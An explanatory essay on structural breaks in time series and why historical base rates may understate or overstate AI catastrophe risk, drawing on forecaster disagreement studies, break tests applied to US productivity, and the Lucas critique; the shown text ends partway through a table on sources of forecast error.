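# Structural breaks and the limits of historical base rates for AI catastrophe

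## What a historical frequency assumes about the future

A base rate is how often an event has occurred in a chosen class of past cases, and forecasters use it as a starting estimate for the next case. If the school bus came late on 12 of the last 100 mornings, a parent can start from a 12% chance that it comes late tomorrow. This estimate assumes that whatever made the bus late before will keep working the same way. A new driver or a closed bridge can suddenly make those records nearly useless. Statisticians and economists call a lasting change of this kind a structural break.

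Part of the disagreement over catastrophic risk from AI is about whether a structural break has occurred or soon will. Some people infer a low risk from the record of earlier technologies. Many technologies have appeared since 1500, but the global catastrophes of that period (events that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade) were wars, famines and epidemics. A forecaster who treats AI as one more technology therefore starts with a probability of catastrophe close to zero. Others reply that AI changes the process that produced the record, so the record no longer applies.

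For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, most of them generalist forecasters with strong track records, and 11 people concerned about AI in April and May 2023. The groups' main question over eight weeks was whether AI would cause human extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years, by 2100. The sceptics ended with a median of 0.12% and the concerned group with 20%. The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the gap doesn't show how opinion is distributed more widely, but the groups' reasons are informative. One of the concerned group's main arguments was that base rates are hard to use for transformative technologies, and the sceptics listed the same point when they summarised the other side's case.

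The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* links part of the gap between sceptical and concerned forecasters to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Both groups therefore rely on historical frequencies, but they disagree about which past process AI resembles. One concerned participant lowered a forecast after learning more about how often other species died out once humans arose.

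A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute summary suggested that relying on historical frequency puts an uneven burden on the two sides. A sceptic can point out that no such catastrophe has ever happened, while a concerned forecaster has to argue in several steps that the future will differ. The reply was that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, which is also a claim about a base rate.

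### From a frequency to a model

A data-generating process is the mechanism that produces a set of observations, described as a probability model. For the school bus, it consists of the drivers' roster, the traffic and the time children take to board, each with its own odds of causing a delay. Nobody sees this process directly, so the parent has to infer it from which mornings the bus is late or on time.

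For rare disasters the simplest model is the Poisson process, in which events arrive independently at a constant average rate. Wrong-number calls to a household come close. There may be two a month, and the date of the last one is no help in guessing the date of the next. The rate is that average, usually written λ. Over t years the expected number of events is λt, and the probability of exactly k events is

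(λt)^k × e^(−λt) / k!

so the probability of no events at all is e^(−λt). A rate of 5% a year means 0.05 expected events a year. (The chance of at least one event in a given year is a shade lower, at 4.9%.) The attraction of the model is that an analyst with very little data has only one number to estimate. The price is that a constant rate is part of the definition.

That constancy is a case of stationarity, the property that the probabilities governing a process do not depend on the date. A well-maintained roulette wheel is stationary because the odds on red are the same in March as in October, even though the results vary from spin to spin. Castle and Hendry (2019), in *Modelling our Changing World*, call a stationary series "ahistoric" because the exact dates of its observations should make little difference. They think almost no social, political, economic or environmental system is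 stationary, since it usually matters whether something happened in 1914, 1929, 1945 or 2008.

A structural break is a lasting change in one or more of the data-generating process's parameters, the fixed numbers in the model, such as λ. For example, when a family replaces its gas boiler with an electric heat pump, the link between cold weather and its electricity bill changes for good. A regime is a stretch of time in which the parameters stay the same, like the years a commuter spends at one address, taking one route to work. A location shift is a break in the long-run mean of a series, as when a new bus lane permanently cuts the average journey from 40 minutes to 30. Other breaks can widen the spread without changing the mean, as when roadworks make some journeys faster and others slower.

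### What pooling does to a changed rate

Suppose that five disasters of some kind occurred in 100 years. The estimated rate is 5/100, or 5% a year, and suppose that this was also the true rate. At the end of the century the rate rises to 25% and stays there. The next ten years bring 2.5 further disasters on average. An analyst who pools the whole record then calculates

(5 + 2.5) / (100 + 10) = 7.5 / 110 ≈ 6.8% a year.

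The true rate is 25%, about 3.7 times the pooled average. The true rate rose by twenty percentage points, while the pooled average rose by less than two. Even if those ten years had five disasters, twice the expected number, the pooled average would be only 9.1%. At the expected pace, the pooled average takes 60 years to reach half the true rate (20 disasters in 160 years, or 12.5%).

The pooled average gives every year equal weight, and the old regime supplies 100 of the 110 years. More data normally improves an estimate, but a longer history would make this one worse because the additional years describe a process that has ended. With 500 years at the old rate instead of 100, the pooled average a decade after the break would be 5.4%.

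An analyst could discard the years before the break and use only the last ten, which would give the right rate on average. But at an annual rate of 25%, there is an 8% chance (e^−2.5) that a decade passes without any disaster, and the analyst would then estimate a rate of zero. Discarding the right years also requires knowing the change-point, the date at which the break occurred. The example specifies that date, but with real data the analyst usually has to estimate it from the same few events.

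### Breaks, drifts and switches

The example assumes a sudden break, but rates can also change gradually. If the rate instead climbs in a straight line from 5% to 25% over the ten years, the decade brings 1.5 disasters on average, and the pooled estimate at the end is 5.9%, further from the true rate than after the sudden break. Using only data from the start of the change onward no longer solves the problem either, because the ten-year average is 15% and the current rate is 25%. When the rate drifts, data become less relevant with age, and there is no clean boundary between usable and unusable years. Castle and Hendry treat evolutionary change and abrupt shifts as separate sources of non-stationarity, with different implications for modelling and forecasting.

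A process whose rate changes can still be stationary if it switches between states by fixed rules, as wet and dry spells roughly do. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 5% in a calm year and 25% in a dangerous one. A calm year has a 2% chance of being followed by a dangerous year, and a dangerous year has an 8% chance of being followed by a calm one. In the long run, a fifth of years are dangerous and the average chance of disaster is 9%. Someone who knows these rules but not the current state would give every year the same 9% chance. This point matters a great deal in the dispute over flood risk.

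The frequency in a long record of the switching process converges on 9%. That is a fair estimate for a year in the distant future, but a poor one for next year if the forecaster knows the current state, because the expected rate is about 5.4% after a calm year and 23.4% after a dangerous one. After a structural break, the frequency in the old data does not converge on the new rate, however long the old record is. If a record contains only one change, from low to high, a forecaster may not be able to tell whether it is a permanent break or the first switch in a repeating pattern.

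### Changed, risen or unknown

People who doubt the historical record tend to conflate the claims that the rate has changed, that it has risen, and that it is unknown. Each claim needs different evidence and supports a different conclusion.

A structural break can make a historical base rate too high or too low. After a city lowers its speed limits, the old accident rate overstates the danger. If AI made epidemics much easier to stop, that would also be a structural break, one that lowered the risk of catastrophe. One of the concerned participants in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues argued that base rates help little if artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most human cognitive work) is transformative enough to bring 15% annual growth. That may well be a good reason to distrust the historical rate, but it doesn't by itself justify a higher one.

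A claim that the rate has risen gives a direction, but it is not much use without a size. It needs support from either a count of events or a mechanism. The concerned group's comparison with the arrival of humans is an argument of this kind, because it gives a reason to expect more extinctions and a set of cases from which someone could try to estimate how many.

A forecaster can lack the evidence to estimate a rate whether the true rate has risen, fallen or stayed the same. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters lack this evidence for extinction from AI. A forecast from past cases, they argue, is accurate only to the extent that the process that generated those cases resembles the one that will generate the event. Coin tosses meet this standard very well. Car insurers meet it well enough, since a different choice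 of past data might move their estimates by something like 20%. Geopolitical events are harder to forecast this way, and extinction from AI falls so far short of the standard that, in their view, it has no usable reference class (the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes the base rate).

In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas-Groff (2023) found that different candidate classes implied starting probabilities of extinction from artificial general intelligence by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The choice of class can therefore change the starting probability by a factor of more than 1,600. A forecaster can have good reasons to give some classes more weight than others, but the estimate then depends much more on those reasons than on counting past events.

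Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, uses a six-sided die to distinguish randomness from ignorance. An observer has seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. The observer knows that at least one and at most four of the six faces have a star, and would estimate one in three from the visible faces alone. These numbers are correct answers to slightly different questions, and they will converge only when the observer sees the hidden faces. Lohn thinks AI risk is like a die with most of its faces hidden. A stated probability of 25% could come from someone with strong evidence on both sides, or from someone with very little evidence that happens to split one to three.

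Not knowing a rate isn't evidence that it is high or low, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, if it works, also removes the support for a confident estimate near zero. But uncertainty in both directions can still raise the average estimate, because a rate near zero can rise much further than it can fall. Suppose the record suggests 0.1% a year, and a forecaster gives 80% to that figure, 10% to a rate ten times higher and 10% to a rate ten times lower. The average is 0.18%, nearly double the original figure. The arithmetic is valid, but the result depends on the weights, which the forecaster chose.

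### Why a failed test settles little

To test whether a rate has changed, statisticians usually assume that it has not and calculate the p-value, which is the probability under that assumption of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. A fair coin gives nine or more heads in ten tosses about 1% of the time, so nine heads has a p-value of about 0.01 in a test for bias towards heads. Researchers commonly reject the assumption of no change when the p-value is below 0.05.

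Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a change of a given size when the change is real. Under the 0.05 convention, a gambler needs at least nine heads in ten tosses to call a coin biased toward heads. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the test has less than a 5% chance of detecting the bias. Seven heads would not be enough to reject fairness, but they would not show that the coin is fair either.

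The same calculation for the disasters is only slightly more encouraging. At the old rate of 5%, ten years bring two or more disasters with probability 9% and three or more with probability 1.4%, so an analyst needs at least three to reject "no change". At the new rate of 25%, three or more occur only 46% of the time, so the analyst will more likely than not fail to detect a fivefold increase. If the rate had only doubled, to 10%, the analyst would detect the change 8% of the time.

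A test can fail to reject a constant rate even when the data are evidence of a rise. If the decade brings exactly two disasters, the p-value is 0.09 and the analyst reports no significant change. But two disasters in ten years are 3.4 times as probable at a rate of 25% as at a rate of 5%, so someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now consider the higher one clearly more likely.

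A decade with no disasters is evidence against a rise in their rate, but its strength depends on the size of the rise. Such a decade is 7.4 times as probable at the old rate as after a fivefold rise, but only 1.6 times as probable as after a doubling. For much rarer events, a quiet decade is almost no evidence. If a catastrophe's rate rose tenfold from 0.1% a year, ten quiet years would still be 90% likely, compared with 99% without the rise.

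Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar problem with trying to settle the matter by comparing forecasters' records. They imagine one forecaster who knows every true probability and another who is identical except for never going below 1%, and so badly overstates the rarest risks. They calculate that an evaluator would have to score about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, or around a trillion under the Brier score, to have a 95% chance of the better forecaster coming out ahead.

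## Testing for a break in US labour productivity

Labour productivity is the amount that workers produce per hour. In the US it grew slowly from the early 1970s, and in the late 1990s economists disagreed about whether its growth rate had permanently increased. A few strong years were not enough to tell, because productivity also rises and falls with the business cycle. A factory with new orders usually gets more out of its existing staff before hiring anyone, so a boom can easily look like a lasting improvement.

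Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, used productivity to demonstrate tests that econometricians had developed over the previous fifteen years. He applied them to durable manufacturing, which makes long-lasting goods such as cars and machinery. According to van Norden (2010), in *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, who later checked the result, Hansen had monthly figures from February 1947 to March 2001 for growth in the ratio of industrial production to average weekly labour hours. His model was a first-order autoregression:

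growth this month = α + ρ × growth last month + error

The coefficients α and ρ determine the long-run average growth rate, which is α/(1 − ρ). If α is 0.2% and ρ is 0.2, growth averages 0.25% a month, and doubling α doubles that average. Hansen tested whether α and ρ had stayed the same for 54 years and concluded that they had not. He found evidence of a break in the mid-1990s, around 1994 in some series and 1997 in others.

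### Chow's test for a known date

Gregory Chow's 1960 test requires the analyst to know the date of the possible break in advance. For example, an analyst with 40 yearly observations of investment and productivity growth could use it to test for a break after year 20, when a tax reform came into force.

1. The analyst fits one straight line to all 40 observations, squares each observation's distance from the line and adds up the squares. This total is the residual sum of squares, or RSS. Here it is 110.
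2. The analyst fits one line to the first 20 observations and another to the last 20. Together, the two lines have an RSS of 90.
3. The analyst compares the two totals:

F = [(RSS of one line − RSS of two lines)/k] / [RSS of two lines/(n − 2k)]

Here n is the number of observations and k is the number of coefficients in each line, which is two (an intercept and a slope). So

F = [(110 − 90)/2] / [90/(40 − 4)] = 10/2.5 = 4.0

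Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because the two can be identical. The numerator of F is the improvement in fit per extra coefficient, and the denominator measures the remaining noise. Without a break, F averages about 1. It exceeds 3.26 only 5% of the time and 4.0 about 2.7% of the time, so an F of 4.0 leads the analyst to reject the assumption of no change.

In *Lectures on Structural Change*, Zivot (2003) simulated 200 observations in which the intercept jumped halfway through. The F statistic for a break was 377 at the true date, 13 a quarter of the way through the data and 11 three quarters of the way through. All three values are significant, so rejecting "no change" at a chosen date doesn't show that the change happened then. In another simulation, only the spread of the errors changed, and the test did not detect the change (F was 1.07).

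### Why searching raises the threshold

Analysts seldom know the date of a break beforehand. In 1960 Richard Quandt proposed testing every plausible date and taking the largest result, which econometricians now call sup-F. The largest of many values tends to be high even if nothing has changed, just as a pupil is unlikely to share a birthday with the child at the next desk but quite likely to share one with somebody in the school.

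With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. That calculation does not apply here because the F values for neighbouring dates come from almost the same data and are far from independent. In 1993, Donald Andrews worked out the distribution of the largest F value, and Zivot lists some of the resulting 5% thresholds for k × F. Searching for the break date instead of fixing it in advance raises the threshold from 3.84 to 8.85 with one coefficient, and from 18.3 to 27.03 with ten coefficients.

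In the example above, k × F is 8.0, which is below the two-coefficient threshold of about 11.7 (an F of about 5.9). The F of 4.0 is therefore significant if the analyst chose year 20 because of the tax reform, but not if the analyst found year 20 by searching. Picking a date by eye because a chart seems to bend there also counts as searching.

These thresholds assume the analyst skips the first and last 15% of dates, since a line through a few points can fit almost any noise. In the 40-year example, the analyst therefore can't test for a break in the last six years. Hansen skipped only 5% at each end, so he could test dates up to 33 months before his data ended. His largest statistic, which is closely related to k × F, was 20.2, with a p-value of 0.0016.

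Van Norden checked whether the lighter trimming had produced this result. He generated 10,000 artificial series that resembled Hansen's but contained no break. With 5% trimming, a test that should have raised a false alarm 1% of the time did so 2.3% of the time. With the usual 15%, the false alarm rate was 1.4%. After correction, Hansen's p-value rose about sixfold, to 0.0097, which is still strong evidence of a break.

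Standard p-values can be much less reliable in shorter series. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, tested a seven-coefficient equation for US GDP on quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The largest statistic was 27, with a standard p-value of 0.008. He then simulated many data sets without a break and counted how often they gave a statistic at least that large. This bootstrap p-value was 0.106, so the evidence for a break was no longer significant.

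A high sup-F doesn't prove that a change was sudden. When Zivot let a slope drift at random, the largest F was 113, and the search identified observation 77 as a break, although nothing special had happened there.

### How precisely the data date a break

The usual estimate of the break date is the one that gives the two lines the smallest combined RSS. Its precision depends on the size of the break relative to the noise. Hansen's lectures set out a method by Jushan Bai for calculating a confidence interval. In the simplest case, where the average of a series changes by δ and the noise has standard deviation σ, the 90% interval is

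estimated date ± 7.7 × (σ/δ)² observations

The interval extends about eight observations either side if the average moves by one standard deviation, and 123 if it moves by a quarter of one. The length of the record does not appear in the formula, because observations far from the break carry almost no information about its date.

Monthly productivity figures are noisy enough to make a break hard to date. strucchange's *US Labor Productivity*, a worked example for the R statistical language, contains Hansen's series and model. The residuals imply that, without a break, the model typically misses a month's growth by about 0.9 percentage points. A lasting rise in growth of two points a year adds only 0.17 points a month, and by the simple formula the interval for the date of such a break would extend about 20 years either side. A rise of five points a year would narrow that to about three years.

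Different methods can also give very different intervals for the date of a break. For the GDP equation, the best estimate is the last quarter of 1980, and Bai's 90% interval runs from the second quarter of 1979 to the second quarter of 1982. Graham Elliott and Ulrich Müller argue that Bai's intervals are too narrow when breaks are small or moderate. Their method gives an interval from the second quarter of 1981 to the second quarter of 2011. It covers thirty years but excludes the best estimate. Hansen thinks it is unclear whether their intervals are too wide. The break in this equation was not significant in the bootstrap, so there may not have been one.

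### Looking for several breaks

A 54-year record could easily contain more than one break. Its 650 months contain about 211,000 possible pairs of break dates and about 46 million sets of three. Bai and Pierre Perron made the search practical with a method that fits each possible regime once, stores its RSS and assembles the best combination from the stored results. The computation grows roughly with the square of the number of observations, however many breaks the analyst allows.

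An analyst can also look for breaks one at a time. After finding the best single date, the analyst splits the record there and tests each part for another break. If a second break turns up, the analyst re-estimates the date of the first. The search ends when adding another break no longer improves the fit significantly.

The results for Hansen's series depend heavily on the settings. The strucchange example puts a single break in December 1981. If the analyst allows two breaks, July 1965 and April 1991 replace that date. The Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, narrowly favours no break. Yet by Chow's formula the December 1981 break has an F of about 9.2, well above the 5.9 needed for significance when the date is chosen by searching the data (assuming that the spread of the errors never changed).

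The mid-1990s break is missing from these dates because the program cannot place a break later than early 1993 under its default setting, which requires each regime to contain at least 15% of the observations.

Jimeno, Moral and Saiz (2006), in *Structural Breaks in Labor Productivity Growth*, studied the wider economy, using quarterly GDP per hour worked in the US and the five largest EU countries. For the US, the sup test for a single break found no significant break, but the Bai–Perron tests indicated at least one. The estimated dates were about 1973, when growth slowed, and 1996–97, when it recovered. The single-break test may have missed them because, when growth falls and later recovers, any single split leaves fast and slow years mixed on at least one side.

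Jimeno and colleagues also credit Hansen with finding both breaks in durable manufacturing, but van Norden reports that Hansen found no evidence of a break in the early 1970s. The strucchange example supports van Norden's reading, because a 1973 date appears only when the analyst asks for five breaks.

### Broken trends and random walks

Perron had already shown in 1989 that a break can mislead economists about whether shocks to a series are permanent. Many had come to think that output and similar series were random walks, in which every surprise permanently changes the level. A bank balance behaves this way, since an unexpected £500 bill leaves it £500 lower in every later month. The alternative is a steady trend with temporary deviations, like a reservoir that falls in a drought and then refills. Statisticians say that a random walk has a unit root, meaning that the coefficient linking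 this period's level to the previous period's is exactly one.

A trend with a single break can look like a random walk. If output drops once and then grows at its old pace, it stays below the old trend line forever. An analyst who fits one unbroken line concludes that all surprises are permanent, although only one was. Perron therefore compared a random walk with a break to a trend with a break, and treated the date of the break as known.

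Perron's choice of date was open to the same objection as the choice of date in Chow's test. In 1992 Eric Zivot and Donald Andrews instead searched the data for the break date, which requires a higher threshold for rejecting a random walk, and found less evidence against random walks than Perron had. Jimeno and colleagues explain that the Zivot-Andrews test allows a break only in the trend, so it compares a broken trend with an unbroken random walk. For most of the productivity series they examined, the test rejected the random walk.

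If productivity follows a random walk, permanent surprises accumulate and the typical forecast error grows with the square root of the horizon, so it is five times as large at 25 years as at one year. If productivity follows a broken trend, errors stay about the same size until the next break, and a forecaster can use all the data since the last break to estimate the trend.

### Watching the data as they arrive

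All the tests so far use a finished record, but a CUSUM (cumulative sum) test can follow a series as it grows. The analyst estimates a model, forecasts each new observation and keeps a running total of the errors. Suppose a family budgets £100 a week for groceries and starts to spend £103 on average. No single week looks odd, but after 30 weeks the total overspend is about £90. If the model still holds, random errors mostly cancel, so the analyst sets a boundary that the total would then rarely cross.

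The method is best at detecting a change in the average. Zivot notes that a CUSUM test has little power to detect other changes in the coefficients, and that better tests exist. A companion test, which adds up squared errors, detects changes in the spread of the errors.

*Monitoring structural change in dynamic econometric models* (Zeileis, Leisch and colleagues, 2005) extended this approach to data that are still coming in. The analyst first chooses a history period in which the relationship was stable, then checks whether each new observation is consistent with it. The strucchange example applies this to Hansen's series, with 1964 to 1979 as the history period. The test signals a break in August 1998 with one boundary and in May 2000 with another. If the break happened in 1994, these signals came roughly four and six years late.

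Economists who relied on judgement were not much quicker. Van Norden cites a review by Rochelle Edge and colleagues, who found that estimates of long-run US productivity growth changed little until 1999 and then rose sharply in 2000. By 2004 most economists dated the acceleration to the mid-1990s. Robert Gordon, one of the best-known sceptics, argued in 2000 that part of the improvement was cyclical, but withdrew that position in 2003 after two more years of rapid growth.

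James Kahn and Robert Rich built a model in which productivity growth switches between high-growth and low-growth regimes, and calculated that it would have detected a 1997 break within about six quarters. But its estimates were unstable. In September 2006 the model gave a probability of well under 10% that the US had been in the low-growth regime in early 2006. By December 2008 its estimate for the same quarter was well over 95%, and 15 months later it was below 60%.

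### How large and how old a break must be

Van Norden measured the delay more systematically with Canadian data on output per worker. He used Andrews's 2003 test for breaks near the end of a record. The test compares how badly the model fits the latest few quarters with how badly it fits earlier stretches of the same length. Van Norden then simulated rises in productivity growth from its average of 1.4% a year and counted how often the test detected them at the 5% level.

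| Growth after the break | Chance of detection after five years | Time until detection is at least 50% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1% a year | 40–50% | About five years |
| 2.8% a year | About 90% | About six quarters |
| 4.2% a year | Nearly 100% | Less than a year |

A rise in productivity growth from 1.4% to 2.1% a year would leave output per worker about 19% higher after 25 years than it would otherwise have been. Yet after five years, an analyst would have no better than an even chance of detecting the rise. Detection would probably take longer in practice, because van Norden's simulations all tested for a break at its true date, which a real analyst would not know. An analyst looking for a change in the rate of rare disasters would have far less data.

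Statistical agencies also revise their figures. Van Norden collected the data Statistics Canada originally published and repeated the test on each quarterly edition from 1990 to 2009. In the first releases, four-year average growth ranged from 0% to 1.8%. Later revisions raised some of these averages by up to 0.5 percentage points and lowered others by up to 0.8. The revisions were therefore as large as the changes an analyst would be trying to detect.

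Data revisions reversed test results in both directions. Strong evidence of a break in early 1999 lasted until the May 2002 revision of GDP, which eliminated it. Data published in 2001 and late 2006 also showed evidence of breaks that later revisions removed. More often, especially in the 1990s, the original figures showed no break but the revised figures did. Some of those later findings may also have been false, because growth had stalled only temporarily.

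The test results changed as new quarters arrived even when van Norden removed the effect of revisions by using the final figures throughout. Most of the apparent breaks appeared during recessions, when a temporary fall in growth is easy to mistake for a lasting one. He had also run hundreds of tests, so some were bound to look significant by chance. After he allowed for a search over dates, significant evidence remained in only two periods, the start of 2001 and the end of 2008. The evidence from 2001 pointed to a Canadian slowdown around 1997, close to when US growth picked up.

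Even a detected break is hard to use in forecasting. Stock and Watson (1994), in *Evidence on Structural Instability in Macroeconomic Time Series Relations*, tested 76 monthly US series and 5,700 relationships between pairs of them, and found widespread instability. But models with coefficients that changed over time had only limited success in forecasting better than models with fixed coefficients.

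It is hard to decide how much old data to keep. Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann showed that the best estimates after a single break use all the later observations and some of the earlier ones, because the earlier data reduce noise, though they also add bias. Complicated rules for choosing how much earlier data to include seem to help only a little, and Hansen recommends splitting the record at the estimated break date, using only the later part and adding economic judgement.

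## The Phillips curve, the Lucas critique and failed forecasts

A test such as Chow's can show that a relationship has changed, but not why. In the 1970s economists debated one possible reason, which could apply to almost any relationship involving people. The relationship may depend on what people expect, and a new policy can change those expectations. The debate began with the Phillips curve, the tendency of inflation to be higher when unemployment is lower.

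In 1958 A. W. Phillips reported that British wages tended to rise faster when unemployment was lower, using data from 1861 to 1957. Many economists came to think a government could use this relationship, known as the Phillips curve, to reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. The US experience in the 1960s seemed to support this view. Unemployment fell from 6.7% in 1961 to 3.5% in 1969, while consumer price inflation rose from 1% to about 5.5%. But in 1975 unemployment was 8.5% and inflation was 9.1%, both higher than in any year of the 1960s.

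Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had warned in the late 1960s that the trade-off between inflation and unemployment would not last. When prices rise faster than people expect, firms mistake the higher prices for stronger demand and hire more workers. Once everyone expects 5% inflation, they build it into wages and contracts, and unemployment returns to its old level while inflation stays at 5%. The 1970s figures fit this account but don't prove it, because the jump in oil prices in 1973–74 also raised both inflation and unemployment.

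### Lucas's argument

The general version of the warning comes from Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Economists at the time compared policies with models of the form

next period's economy = F(this period's economy, policy, θ, random shocks)

where θ stands for the model's coefficients, such as the share of extra income that households spend. They estimated θ from past data, put a proposed policy into the equation and simulated the result. This procedure works only if θ stays the same when the policy changes.

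Lucas thought it generally would not. The coefficients summarise decisions by households and firms, which depend on their forecasts of future income, prices and taxes. A new policy changes what they are forecasting, so sensible people change how they decide. The coefficients θ are therefore a function θ(λ) of the policy rule λ. Uneasy Money's *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013) summarises Lucas's conclusion that policymakers can't rely on an estimated relationship to persist once they adopt a policy meant to exploit it. Lucas claimed little originality for this and credited Friedman, John Muth and Frank Knight.

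Lucas's example of an investment tax credit, which refunds part of the price of new equipment, shows how large the effect could be. Economists had estimated the effect of such credits by assuming that firms regarded every change as permanent. But a firm that expects the credit to disappear next year has an extra reason to buy now. With a 14% cost of capital and 15% annual depreciation, Lucas calculated that a frequent but always short-lived credit would raise the capital firms want by about seven times as much as a permanent one. For a credit that typically lasts one year and then disappears for five, the ratio was about 4.5. He assumed that firms adjust fully within a year and expected more realistic delays to reduce these ratios somewhat.

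Lucas accepted that such models could be useful for forecasting. If the policy rule stays the same, θ does too, and even a slow drift in θ barely affects a forecast for the next few quarters. He objected to treating a model's short-term success as evidence that it could predict the effects of a policy nobody had tried.

### How confused sellers produce a Phillips curve

Suppose a baker can charge 4% more for bread than expected. If only bread has become more expensive, it is worth baking more. If all prices have risen by 4%, flour, wages and the baker's own shopping cost more too, so the baker has no reason to bake more. The baker sees only the price of bread and has to guess how much of the rise is specific to bread.

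In Lucas's model, each seller's price is the general price level plus a relative component. The two vary independently with normal distributions, and sellers know both variances. The best guess then attributes to the relative component a fixed share of any surprise:

weight = variance of relative prices / (variance of relative prices + variance of the general price level)

The second variance measures how far the general price level tends to stray from what people expected. Averaged over all sellers, relative movements cancel, leaving

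output above normal = β × weight × (price level − expected price level)

where β is the response of sellers who are certain that their relative price has risen.

Let β be 1. If both variances are 1, the weight is 0.5, and an unexpected 4% rise in all prices increases output by 2%. If erratic policy raises the variance of the general price level to 9, the weight falls to 0.1 and the same surprise increases output by only 0.4%. Sellers' tastes and technology haven't changed, but they have learned that a higher price for their product usually means higher prices everywhere.

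Even without any change in these variances, a government that tried to use the curve would be disappointed. Suppose the weight is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2%, which is also what people expect. An economist who plots past data finds

output above normal = 0.5 × inflation − 1

and predicts that 6% inflation will keep output 2% above normal. But when people come to expect 6%, the constant falls from −1 to −3, and output is back at normal. The old equation described the old data correctly. Its constant contained the old expected inflation rate, and nothing in the data would have told the economist so.

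In *Some International Evidence on Output-Inflation Tradeoffs* (1973), Lucas had already looked for the predicted change in the weight, using annual data for 18 countries from 1951 to 1967. For each country he estimated how much of an additional 1% of total spending became output, rather than higher prices, in the same year. The estimate was 0.91% for the US, where spending grew fairly steadily, but 0.01% for Argentina and 0.02% for Paraguay, the only two countries where spending was far more erratic. The other estimates were all between 0.29% and 0.91%.

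The contrast is large and in the predicted direction, but it depends on two countries, Argentina and Paraguay. Lucas acknowledged that his sample provided essentially two points, one for volatile economies and one for stable ones. Among the sixteen stable economies, his published figures give a correlation of only about −0.2 between the variance of spending growth and the output response. Argentina and Paraguay also differed from the US in many ways besides the volatility of their spending.

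### Looking for the critique in the data

A more direct test compares the same economy before and after a policy change. In 1983 Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard defined super-exogeneity, the condition an equation must meet to survive such a change. A policy variable is super-exogenous for an equation if economists can estimate the equation's coefficients without modelling how policymakers set the variable, and those coefficients stay the same when policymakers change how they set it.

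Suppose an economist wants to know whether an equation linking how much money people hold to interest rates would remain accurate under a new interest-rate policy. One version of the test has three steps.

1. The economist models interest rates on their own and finds the dates when their behaviour changed.
2. The economist estimates the equation for money holdings.
3. The economist adds terms to that equation that allow it to shift at the dates from step 1, and tests whether they improve the fit.

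If the way interest rates behaved changed but the money equation did not, the critique doesn't apply to that equation for those changes. The test is uninformative if the behaviour of interest rates never changed.

Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's 1976 paper and recorded what evidence it presented. They found virtually no empirical evidence for the critique. Tests of super-exogeneity had rejected the critique for a number of relationships, including their own example, UK money demand. Economists had cited the critique far more often than they had tested it. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) made a similar complaint and developed tests for whether small economic models stay the same when policy changes.

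Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, tried to explain why evidence for the critique was hard to find. Most studies concluded that the way the Federal Reserve set interest rates changed around 1980, yet equations that predicted output and inflation from past data often seemed stable. He simulated economies in which people look ahead and know the central bank's rule, so the critique was true by construction. Each economy ran for 120 quarters under one rule and then 120 under another, with rules based on estimates for the Federal Reserve before and after its change. He then used the simulated data to fit equations that left out expectations, and applied Chow's test for a break at the date the rule changed.

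The test should wrongly reject stability in 5% of samples. Across combinations of economy, equation and rules, it rejected stability in a median of 6% of samples and at most 15.8%. The low rate partly reflects weak tests, but the coefficients had also moved very little. The sum of the coefficients on past inflation, which measures how persistent inflation is, differed by at most 0.18 between rules in the same economy. Rudebusch concluded that changes in US policy had been too small, and their link to the coefficients too weak, for the critique to matter much.

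The simulations leave out some of the effects Lucas had in mind. The equations had no constants, so a new inflation target could not show up as a break. Rudebusch called the effect of a new target obvious and said he did not consider it. He also found larger shifts when output responded more strongly to interest rates. Two of the estimated pre-1980 rules made the simulated economy unstable because they raised interest rates by less than inflation rose, so he had to make them about 30% more responsive.

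*The Lucas critique and the stability of empirical models* (2009) revisits the question with a model in which the central bank's response to inflation can be too weak to keep inflation stable. Inflation can then follow several different paths, and expectations help determine which one occurs. In these simulations, changing the policy rule altered both the coefficients and the spread of the errors. Once the tests allowed for the changing spread, the critique did matter empirically. The result of Rudebusch's test may therefore depend on his assumption that policy before 1980 was just strong enough to keep inflation stable.

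A failure to find breaks is also weak evidence of stability, because tests rarely detect some very large ones. Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, simulated two linked series for 120 periods and changed the coefficients halfway through. Three of the four coefficients that linked each period to the last changed sign, but the means stayed at zero. Even when applied at the true date of the change, the test detected it less than 25% of the time. A model fitted to all 120 periods blended the two regimes and often gave the wrong sign for the effect of a shock. A government that relied on that model could push the economy the wrong way, even though the model had passed its stability tests.

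### Why location shifts cause most forecast failures

Hendry instead concludes from the same simulation that a break so hard to detect can't harm forecasts much. He and Michael Clements argue that serious forecast failures usually result from a location shift, a change in a variable's average, whatever the cause. A war, a new tax or a financial innovation can produce such a shift without any change in how people respond to policy.

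Their argument rests on a breakdown of the forecast error into its sources. Take a series that is pulled back towards its mean:

next value = μ + ρ × (current value − μ) + shock

Here μ is the mean and ρ is the persistence, the share of any gap that remains one period later. A forecaster can be wrong about either parameter for three reasons.

| Reason for the error | Effect if the mean is wrong | Effect if the persistence is wrong |
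|---|---|---|
| The parameter has changed | Forecasts miss in the same direction | Averages out |
| The model has the wrong form | Averages out if the model fits past data well and its constant is free to adjust | Averages out |
| The sample is limited | Averages out under the same condition | Averages out |

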